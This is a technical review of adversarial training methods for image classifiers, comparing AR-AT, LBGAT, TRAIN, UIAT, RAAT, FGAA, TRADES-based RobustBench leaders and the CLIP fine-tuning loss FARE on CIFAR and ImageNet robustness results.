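An alignment penalty can lower clean accuracy because it changes the clean features as well as the attacked ones. If it treats both alike, it pulls clean features towards features that an attack has distorted. Waseda and colleagues blocked this pull and gave clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers. Together, the two changes raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.93% to 85.51% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 49.30%. Other methods align attacked images with a second network or with an easier version of the image. Researchers disagree about why these changes help, and two papers from 2026 attribute the accuracy loss to something else.

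### Two pulls in one penalty

Waseda and colleagues start from plain alignment, which adds the cosine distance between clean and attacked features to a cross-entropy on both images. Write $h$ for the clean features, $h'$ for the attacked ones, and $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for a stop-gradient, which makes training treat a value as a constant. The penalty then splits into two one-way terms:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(h', h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Dist}\big(h', \mathrm{sg}(h)\big)}_{\text{moves attacked features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{sg}(h'), h\big)}_{\text{moves clean features}}\Big].$$

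The two terms have the same value but different gradients. Waseda and colleagues call the left term's effect "purification" because it removes the attack's distortion from the attacked features. They call the right term's effect "corruption" because it adds the distortion to the clean features. To fix this, they keep only the left term.

Two losses have a gradient conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step that lowers one tends to raise the other. With plain alignment, the cosine between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss stayed near zero during training, and the gradients conflicted on more than 40% of the parameters. This is only weak evidence of a conflict, because two unrelated gradients would also have a cosine near zero and would disagree on about half of the parameters. A second experiment is more convincing, because training with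 only the corrupting term produced a strong conflict, while training with only the purifying term largely removed it.

However, the corrupting term is not always harmful. Suppose a network has a single linear feature $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where both weights equal 1 and a higher value indicates the correct class. A clean image at (1, 0) has a feature value of 1, and an attack that moves it to (1, −0.1) lowers the value to 0.9. With a squared distance, the purifying term pushes $w_1$ up by 0.2 and $w_2$ down by 0.02. The corrupting term pushes $w_1$ down by 0.2, which opposes classification. But the two pushes on $w_1$ cancel, so the full penalty only lowers $w_2$, the weight that the attack exploits. Any harm in a real network must come from something this example lacks, such as non-linear layers or normalisation.

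### Shared normalisation mixes two distributions

During training, batch normalisation usually rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. If a channel averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 2, which matches neither group's average. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem.

Their remedy gives each group its own normalisation layers during training and shares all the other weights. At test time, every image goes through the layers trained on attacked images, so there is no need to detect whether an input has been attacked.

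The table shows how each change affected plain alignment on a ResNet-18. "Gradient cosine" is the average cosine between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss on CIFAR-10.

| Added to plain alignment | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient cosine | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 | 60.23 | 19.66 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 | 61.55 | 20.15 |
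| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 | 62.41 | 22.45 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 | 67.04 | 22.25 |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient removed the gradient conflict but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Separate normalisation raised both even though the gradient cosine similarity stayed low, so gradient conflict can't be the whole explanation. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the stop-gradient weakens the penalty, which lets clean and attacked features drift further apart and worsens the mixture problem. When combined with separate normalisation, the stop-gradient helped on CIFAR-10 and added 4.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

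Normalisation mattered even more for robustness on the larger WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-10, separate normalisation layers alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31%, and adding the stop-gradient raised it by only another 0.7 points.

### The full AR-AT method

AR-AT (Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training) combines both changes with a predictor, a small two-layer network $m$ that estimates the clean features from the attacked ones:

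$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR-AT}} = \alpha\,L(x', y) + \beta\,L_{\text{aux}}(x, y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(m(h(x')),\, \mathrm{sg}(h_{\text{aux}}(x))\big).$$

The subscript "aux" marks the network with the normalisation layers for clean images. Attacked features change between epochs as the attack changes, and the predictor $m$ can absorb some of that variation. The predictor also loosens the constraint, since the attacked features no longer have to equal the clean ones if $m$ can recover the clean ones from them. In one ablation, the predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 87.23%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 49.30%. Another table in the paper gives 86.29% for what appears to be the same configuration, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

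The full method also does two other things:

- It sets $\alpha$ to the previous epoch's clean training accuracy and $\beta$ to $1-\alpha$, so attacked images get more weight as the network learns the clean ones.
- It applies the penalty at every ReLU output in the last stage of the network. On a ResNet-18, this reached 87.93% clean accuracy, against 86.28% for the penultimate layer alone, with about the same accuracy under PGD-20.

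When Waseda and colleagues switched to the normalisation layers for clean images at test time, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but PGD-20 accuracy fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. AR-AT's target features therefore come from an almost undefended classifier that shares most of its weights with the robust one and, in effect, serves as its normally trained teacher. The method depends on batch normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether it can work in transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation.

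### How AR-AT compares

Two methods in the main comparison use a separate teacher network: LBGAT, from *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), and ARREST, from Suzuki and colleagues (2023). All results are for CIFAR-10, and the ARREST scores come from the ARREST paper.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-10: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
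| Standard adversarial training | 83.77 | 42.42 | 86.06 | 46.26 |
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 | 84.33 | 51.75 |
| MART | 82.15 | 47.83 | 86.10 | 49.11 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 | 48.85 | 88.19 | 52.56 |
| ARREST | 86.63 | 46.14 | 90.24 | 50.20 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 | 90.89 | 50.77 |
| AR-AT, averaged weights | 86.44 | 50.28 | 90.06 | 54.03 |

AR-AT's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, it beats TRADES by 6.6 points on clean images but by only half a point under AutoAttack, and that half point is about the standard deviation of AR-AT's five runs. On the larger network, it is less robust than both TRADES and LBGAT unless it averages its weights over training, which the baselines did not do. Training with a slightly larger perturbation budget, 9/255, brought it to 89.83% clean and 52.60% AutoAttack accuracy, which makes it about as robust as LBGAT and more accurate on clean images.

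The robustness comparison with TRADES is also uneven, because Waseda and colleagues ran TRADES with the defaults of its public code, including a weight decay of 0.0002, but used 0.0005 for AR-AT. In tests by Pang, Yang and colleagues, the smaller value lowered TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy by 2.9 points. Weight decay hardly affects clean accuracy, so it can't explain AR-AT's lead there.

AR-AT's results on CIFAR-100 were similar. With a ResNet-18, it reached 67.51% clean accuracy, nearly 13 points above TRADES, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 23.38%, compared with 23.60% for TRADES and 26.04% for MART. AR-AT took 15% longer per batch than standard adversarial training, while TRADES took 51% longer.

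This gain does not come from making clean and attacked features as similar as possible. Plain alignment gave the highest cosine similarity, 0.9985, but neither the best clean accuracy nor the best robustness. TRADES had a similarity of 0.9693, AR-AT 0.9450, standard adversarial training 0.9423 and LBGAT 0.9236. LBGAT was about as robust as AR-AT despite having the least similar features. High similarity can also mean that the features of different classes have moved closer together. In a two-dimensional plot of the clean features, the classes are less distinct under plain alignment than under AR-AT, which is consistent with this explanation.

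### Features or logits?

Waseda and colleagues also applied their fixes to TRADES to see whether they depend on penalising features. Asym-TRADES keeps a KL penalty on the outputs but blocks its gradient to the clean prediction, and it normalises clean and attacked images separately. It adds a cross-entropy on attacked images, which TRADES doesn't have.

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
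|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Asym-TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asym-TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asym-TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |

The two fixes again depend on each other. Together they add more than four points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but removing either one eliminates nearly all of that gain.

Waseda and colleagues conclude that penalising features can work better than penalising logits, because AR-AT reached 87.82% clean accuracy against 85.62% for Asym-TRADES. But AR-AT also has a predictor and penalises several layers. The closest match to Asym-TRADES is a simpler version of AR-AT with a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a penalty on the last layer only. It had 85.51% clean and 49.30% AutoAttack accuracy, almost the same as Asym-TRADES. The practical advantage of features may be that a network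 has many layers of them to penalise but only one set of logits.

### A normally trained teacher

Instead of using the robust network's own clean features as the target, LBGAT trains an ordinary network $T$ on clean images and ties the robust network to its logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LBGAT}} = \underbrace{-\log p^{T}_y(x)}_{\text{teacher, clean image}} + \;\gamma\,\big\|z(x') - z^{T}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

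The penalty is the same squared distance as in ALP, but the two sets of logits come from different networks. The robust network has no cross-entropy loss of its own, so it learns its classes entirely from the teacher. A simpler version, BGAT, uses a teacher that is already trained. The LBGAT paper argues that a fixed teacher's decision boundary may be unsuitable for a robust network, so LBGAT trains both networks at once and the penalty also updates the teacher.

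Waseda and colleagues attribute LBGAT's success to the same two fixes as in AR-AT. Separate networks have separate normalisation layers, and they say this separation also stops gradients from flowing between the clean and attacked branches. The second claim is only partly true, because LBGAT's penalty does move the teacher's logits towards those of the attacked images. The harmful gradient still exists, but it changes the teacher's weights, which the robust classifier doesn't use at test time. In one of their experiments, plain alignment also became more robust when the clean and attacked branches had separate weights, which supports the broader explanation.

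*Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2024) objects to this two-way influence. Its method, TRAIN, trains the teacher on clean images alone, so attacked images cannot affect it. It also stops asking the robust network to copy the teacher's outputs and asks it to preserve which images are neighbours. Let $p_{i|j}$ be the strength of the link between images $i$ and $j$ in the teacher's feature space, and $q_{i|j}$ the same quantity in the robust network. The penalty is

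$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TP}} = \sum_{i,j}\Big[p_{i|j}\log\frac{p_{i|j}}{q_{i|j}} + (1-p_{i|j})\log\frac{1-p_{i|j}}{1-q_{i|j}}\Big].$$

If the teacher links two images with a strength of 0.8 and the robust network links them with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds about 0.19 to the loss. The robust network can place its classes anywhere, as long as it keeps the same images close together as the teacher does.

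The results below are for WRN-34-10, with one random seed.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.69 | 48.95 | 60.44 | 24.81 |
| Standard, with TRAIN | 88.85 | 50.89 | 66.39 | 25.81 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 51.91 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| TRADES, with TRAIN | 87.30 | 53.09 | 65.28 | 28.25 |

The plain TRADES scores come from the LBGAT paper, so those rows may overstate what TRAIN adds. A sweep over the weight of TRAIN's penalty gives a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100, TRADES reached 57.99% clean accuracy and 31.53% accuracy under PGD-20 with the weight at zero. At the default weight, it reached 65.28% and 33.90%, so the gain in clean accuracy is still more than seven points.

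The TRAIN experiments also test whether a fully trained teacher is a poor target. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a pre-trained teacher gave 65.15% clean and 24.91% AutoAttack accuracy, while a teacher trained alongside the robust network gave 66.39% and 25.81%. LBGAT's explanation for the benefit of joint training is that the teacher can adapt to the robust network, but TRAIN's teacher cannot adapt, so the benefit there must come from timing. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* suggests that the two networks' feature spaces stay closer together early in training, when the teacher is also unfinished.

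ARREST combines cross-entropy on attacked images with a cosine penalty that pulls their features towards a fixed teacher's features for the clean originals. Its clean accuracy was high, but on the ResNet-18 it was almost three points less robust than AR-AT. One likely reason is that the teacher, an ordinary classifier, relies partly on details that an attack can easily change, and a robust network cannot reproduce those details under attack.

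### An easier version of the image

In *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend*, the researchers avoid misclassified targets by replacing the clean image with an inverse adversarial example, which they make by running the attack backwards. Each step changes the pixels to lower the classification loss instead of raising it:

$$\check{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon'}\Big(\check{x}^{t} - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{inv}}(\check{x}^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

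The budget $\epsilon'$ is 4/255, half of the attack's. $L_{\text{inv}}$ is the cross-entropy plus a term that keeps the features of $\check{x}$ near those of the clean image and away from those of the attacked one. The network then trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check{x})\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \lambda = 3.5.$$

For example, if the first class is correct and the reversed attack changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the target becomes correct. The target will stay wrong for images whose predictions can't be corrected by a perturbation limited to 4/255.

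Running a second attack for every image is slow, so the main method, UIAT, keeps one helpful perturbation per class and updates it with a single gradient step per batch. It also averages the target predictions over epochs. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, UIAT reached 85.01% clean and 49.11% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 5.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 points in AutoAttack accuracy.

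The ablation makes the explanation less certain. With a separate helpful perturbation for each image, clean accuracy was 83.97% and AutoAttack accuracy was 48.33%. Sharing one perturbation per class raised clean accuracy to 85.19% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.63%. Adding the feature term and averaging then recovered the lost robustness. The shared perturbation is less precise for any single image, so correcting individual mistakes can't be the only source of the gain. The ablation also has no version of this loss that uses the ordinary clean prediction as the target.

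UIAT's advantage over TRADES also depends on the test budget. When both networks were trained at 8/255, UIAT was more robust at test budgets up to 8/255 and less robust at larger ones.

### RAAT: should the features stay the same at all?

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, blame a different misalignment, between the input and the features. They argue that an attacked image is a different input, and that the network's features should reflect the difference as long as its prediction stays the same. In their view, standard adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it requires the same label everywhere within the perturbation budget, which makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated.

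One experiment tested the effect of boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but gets wrong after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with the attack on these images either weakened to 0.8/255 or removed. Robust accuracy barely changed, and the weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness.

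That contrast may partly reflect group size. Few images may fail under such a small attack, and changing how a network trains on a small group would have little effect regardless of which images it contained. The MART experiment avoided this problem by using groups of equal size.

Wang, Ye and colleagues define robust alignment as a condition on the features $h_l$ at every layer $l$. For every fraction $\mu$ of the attack $\Delta = x' - x$,

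$$h_l(x + \mu\Delta) - h_l(x) = \mu\,\big(h_l(x') - h_l(x)\big).$$

Half of the perturbation should therefore produce half of the change in the features. A network whose features do not change under the attack also satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero. So does any purely linear network, however vulnerable, and Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The condition only requires any change in the features to be smooth along the attack, so robustness has to come from the rest of the loss.

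The training method, RAAT, doesn't impose this condition directly. Its penalty, DICAR, takes two random augmentations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of an image, such as different crops, attacks both, and blends the results with a random weight $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DICAR}} = \mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(b\,x_1' + (1-b)\,x_2'\big),\;\; b\,p(x_1) + (1-b)\,p(x_2)\Big).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The network's prediction for the blended attacked image should match the same blend of its predictions for the two clean images.

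In practice, RAAT's penalty is close to that of TRADES. When $b = 1$, it compares the prediction for an attacked image with the prediction for its clean version. It acts only on output probabilities, and no term measures how the hidden features move. It is also much weaker than the TRADES penalty. For clean probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and attacked ones of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the JS divergence is 0.05, which RAAT gives a weight of 1. For the same pair, the TRADES penalty at $\beta = 6$ is 1.25. Some of RAAT's clean accuracy may come from this weaker penalty.

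The supporting theorem shows that DICAR penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output, which fits the aim of smooth changes. But the theorem holds only as the attack budget shrinks to zero. In that limit it describes blending between augmentations, and we can infer little from it about attacks of 8/255.

RAAT applies DICAR to correctly classified images, and trains with a tenth of the perturbation budget on any image where that is enough to fool the network. RAAT++ uses MART's boosted cross-entropy and weighted KL term. Cons-AT, an earlier method, penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked augmentations of the same image. The table gives averages over three runs with a ResNet-18.

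| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 24.51 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 | 53.12 | 25.32 |

RAAT improves on standard adversarial training in every column, by about one point on CIFAR-10. Its lead over Cons-AT is within the spread between runs, so these results don't show that blending adds anything to an ordinary consistency penalty. RAAT++ is better under PGD but loses several points of clean accuracy.

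A version built on ReBAT, a stronger training recipe that averages weights, reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. The comparisons omit LBGAT and AR-AT, which are both relevant to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. RAAT's mean is 42.1, while the figures Waseda and colleagues report for AR-AT on the same architecture average 45.4.

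### FGAA: aligning which features are active

Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, start from the opposite idea, that clean and attacked images should activate the same features. They count a channel as active if its average activation is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the largest channel's. With $A$ and $A'$ for the sets of active channels on a clean image and its attacked copy, their overlap ratio is

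$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A \cup A'|}.$$

If two images each activate ten channels and share six of them, the ratio of shared channels to all activated channels is 6/14, or 0.43. Kuang and colleagues found that adversarial training raised this overlap and that more robust networks tended to have more of it.

FGAA, short for Fine-Grained Activation Alignment, has no term that measures this overlap. It adds small classifiers to the last block of the network and multiplies every feature value by the classifier's weight for one class. That class is the true label in training and the predicted one at test time. The loss adds the cross-entropy of these classifiers on attacked images:

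$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FGAA}} = -\log p_y(x') + \frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{\Gamma}-\log p^{(i)}_y(x'),$$

where $p^{(i)}$ is the output of the $i$-th classifier. The ResNet-18 has two, with $\lambda = 2$.

This resembles the reverse attention in ANCRA, which made the final output a bad target for attacks. FGAA has the same problem. The table shows how one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies with the output the attack targets. The network's clean accuracy is 86.19%.

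| Attack target | PGD-20 (%) | 100-step PGD variant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 92.34 | 92.19 |
| Second FGAA classifier | 92.75 | 93.24 |
| Final output and both classifiers | 62.18 | 63.45 |
| First FGAA classifier | 40.92 | 38.48 |

The FGAA network was more accurate when its final output was attacked than it was on clean images. Kuang and colleagues report 62.18% accuracy as their main result, but attacking only the first classifier cut accuracy to 38.48%. Standard adversarial training kept 42.75% under the same 100-step attack, so FGAA was less robust than this baseline against the strongest attack tested on it.

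Other results suggest the same. FGAA scored 57.47% under PGD-20 without adversarial training, and an adversarially trained version kept 36.43% at a budget of 32/255. The reported AutoAttack accuracy of 62.68% doesn't resolve the question, because plain adversarial training scores 56.20% under AutoAttack in the same table but only 45.50% under the weaker PGD-20 in another. The improvement in clean accuracy, from 83.60% to 86.19%, is more believable because it doesn't depend on any attack.

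### Where the explanations conflict

The activation-overlap explanation predicts that robustness should rise as clean and attacked features become more alike. Measurements by Waseda and colleagues contradict this, at least for cosine similarity, since plain alignment produced nearly identical clean and attacked features but was less robust than LBGAT. RAAT's explanation, that forcing different inputs onto the same features is harmful, fits that result better. But it doesn't explain why AR-AT, which also penalises the difference between clean and attacked features, gained more clean accuracy than RAAT did.

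The methods also treat misclassified images in conflicting ways. In the MART experiment, robustness fell sharply when the network stopped training on attacked versions of these images. RAAT's loss, as written, uses an attack of only 0.8/255 whenever an attack of that size leaves the network wrong, which covers most misclassified images. RAAT was still slightly more robust than standard adversarial training. UIAT keeps the full attack on misclassified images and changes the target. No experiment here compares the three treatments with the rest of the training setup held fixed.

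Most of the lost accuracy comes from adversarial training itself, and gradient conflict and mixed normalisation explain only part of it. Standard adversarial training has neither problem, because it uses no alignment penalty and no clean images. Its ResNet-18 still reached only 83.77% clean accuracy in tests by Waseda and colleagues, while Kuang and colleagues got 94.21% from the same architecture with ordinary training. Plain alignment reached 82.93%, less than a point below standard adversarial training. AR-AT reached 87.82%, so it recovers more accuracy than the alignment penalty removes.

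Some of that recovery may come from training on clean images through their own normalisation layers rather than from alignment. Waseda and colleagues report no AR-AT run without the alignment penalty, and the smallest weight they tried was 10. On the ResNet-18, raising the weight from 10 to 30 changed clean accuracy by 0.03 points. On WRN-34-10, raising it from 10 to 100 improved both clean accuracy, from 89.21% to 91.29%, and PGD-20 accuracy, from 48.71% to 52.24%.

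## Which of these losses do the strongest robust models use?

TRADES is still the usual base loss for the strongest robust CIFAR networks, and none of them is known to use a term from ATDA, CADA or PCL. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now about 20 points higher than the original TRADES network's, but nearly all the gain came from generated training images, longer training and larger networks. Feature losses are more common when researchers make an already trained network robust, because its original features provide a fixed target.

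### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is usually their AutoAttack score. In April 2026, the original TRADES network ranked 67th of the 98 defences on its CIFAR-10 list, TLA ranked 77th and PCL 96th. ATDA and CADA were not on the list.

Two groups hold most of the top places on RobustBench. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained TRADES networks on generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, scaled up the same method. RobustBench doesn't record training losses, so the table includes only leading entries whose loss is documented elsewhere. In a name like WRN-94-16, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width.

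| Dataset | Rank | Training loss | Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| | 3 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| | 5 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| | 9 | TRADES, modified KL | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| | 10 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
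| CIFAR-100 | 1 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| | 4 | TRADES, modified KL | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 73.85 | 39.18 |
| | 5 | TRADES, β = 5 | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 72.58 | 38.77 |

The modified KL is an earlier version of the generalised loss by Cui and colleagues. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network trained with it is 0.4 points more robust than a plain TRADES network with the same architecture and number of generated images. Its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-100.

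The other CIFAR-10 entries in the top ten change the architecture, combine two networks or alter a network after training. The second-place entry is the leading network with an added operator that sparsifies its features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a mixture of a WRN-70-16 and a second network in third place, with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher than the top entry's, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. The mixing itself requires no training.

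On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, it is less clear which loss the strongest models use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists two large Swin transformers at the top, with 59.68% and 59.56% robust accuracy and almost 79% clean accuracy, but doesn't show whether either used TRADES. It does show large gains from newer networks and training recipes. A ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, while a ConvNeXt-T of similar size from 2023 has 49.46%. The ConvNeXt-T comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme strongly affect robustness. One such change was using a few convolutions instead of the layer that cuts an image into patches.

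### Where the 20 points came from

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on that dataset, so generating extra images for the classifier required no new photographs. Their classifier still beat the best network trained with extra real images, which had 66.6% robust accuracy.

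The table shows one line of development from the original TRADES network to the current leader. Every network in it uses TRADES, with β = 6 for the first and β = 5 for the rest.

| Network and training | AutoAttack (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network, WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | |
| WRN-28-10, newer training recipe | 54.37 | 1.3 |
| Same, with 20 million generated images | 64.27 | 9.9 |
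| Same, with longer training and larger batches | 67.31 | 3.0 |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 70.69 | 3.4 |
| WRN-94-16, 300 million better images | 73.71 | 3.0 |

Generated images account for almost half of the gain. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed when they added these images, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The first million images brought accuracy to 63.35%, and the next 19 million added less than a percentage point at that network size and training length.

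The later gains also depend on the generated images. Without them, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%, even with early stopping. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised it from 63.7% to 67.3%. The images also nearly eliminated the overfitting that Rice and colleagues had found. Without them, robust accuracy fell by nine points between the best epoch and the last, but with 500,000 or more it barely fell.

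Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the generated images. With a million images from a diffusion model, it rose from 57.8% to 63.4% when the model took 20 denoising steps instead of five.

The weight on the TRADES penalty, β, makes less difference with this much data. When Wang and colleagues raised β from 2 to 5 with a million generated images, robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. In the original sweep on a ResNet-18, the same increase in β changed both accuracies by more than twice as much.

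### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs to predict the TRADES loss on attacked test images. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, it has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but scaling can't reduce $E$. Better generated images lower both $B$ and $E$.

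The fit suggested that the leading WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a smaller model, WRN-82-8, on more images. It has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and was 0.9 points more robust.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. To see why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the top network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Reaching that limit with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the top network.

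This is a problem for alignment losses as well as for testing, because these losses assume that an attack leaves the true class unchanged. If an attack alters a picture of a horse so that people see a dog, TRADES still trains the network to give the same answer as for the original picture. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks used in training can produce such images too.

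### Transformers with the same loss

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores than the leaderboard's top CIFAR entries. The team kept TRADES and the 50 million images from Wang and colleagues, but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. Their largest network, with 302 million parameters, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and just under 75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.45% and 44.07%.

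Part of the transformer's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from training for 10,000 epochs, compared with 2,000 for the WRN-70-16. After 2,000 epochs, the transformer scored 72.17%, 1.5 points ahead of the WRN-70-16.

Transformers need the generated images at least as much as convolutional networks do. A smaller transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while one trained on 90% generated images reached 73.8%. Raising β from 2 to 6 changed the smaller network's AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.6 points but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, so a low β looks better for networks like this.

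### Diffusion features as a target

A feature loss has now been added to this recipe as well. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use the diffusion model's internal features as a target, in addition to training on the images it generates. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda \cos\big(m(h(x')),\; s(x_t)\big).$$

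Here $x_t$ is the image with a little noise added, and $s(x_t)$ is the vector that the frozen diffusion model computes from it. The small trainable network $m$ maps the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space, so the two sets of features don't have to be identical.

Huang and colleagues chose this target because a diffusion model has to recognise the content of noisy images. A linear classifier on the diffusion model's frozen features resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network, though it fell well short of an adversarially trained one. They report that the extra term improves clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the same diffusion model supplies both the images and the target features, so the extra term adds no training data.

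Because the target is frozen, this term doesn't pull clean features towards attacked ones, as CADA's domain loss does.

### FARE: keeping CLIP's embedding in place

CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions to embeddings in a shared space, where an image is close to text that describes it. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases like "a photo of a frog". Many systems that answer questions about images, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, also use CLIP's image network to process them. An attack that changes the image embedding can therefore affect all of these systems.

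Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune the image network with a loss called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). With $h_0$ for the original network and $h$ for the fine-tuned one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|h(x') - h_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

FARE needs no labels because its training target is the original embedding of the clean image. The attack doesn't need labels either, since it searches for the altered image whose embedding is furthest from that target. Any collection of images would therefore work for training.

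The loss also constrains the embeddings of clean images, without a separate term, because the clean image is itself within the attack budget. Its new embedding can therefore be no further from the original than the worst attacked embedding is. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in an image's embedding means a small change in its cosine similarity to any text. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

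A fixed target also rules out the failures that affect some of the other losses. Mapping every image to one point, swapping two classes or scaling up all the features would each move embeddings away from their originals and raise the loss. But FARE also preserves CLIP's mistakes.

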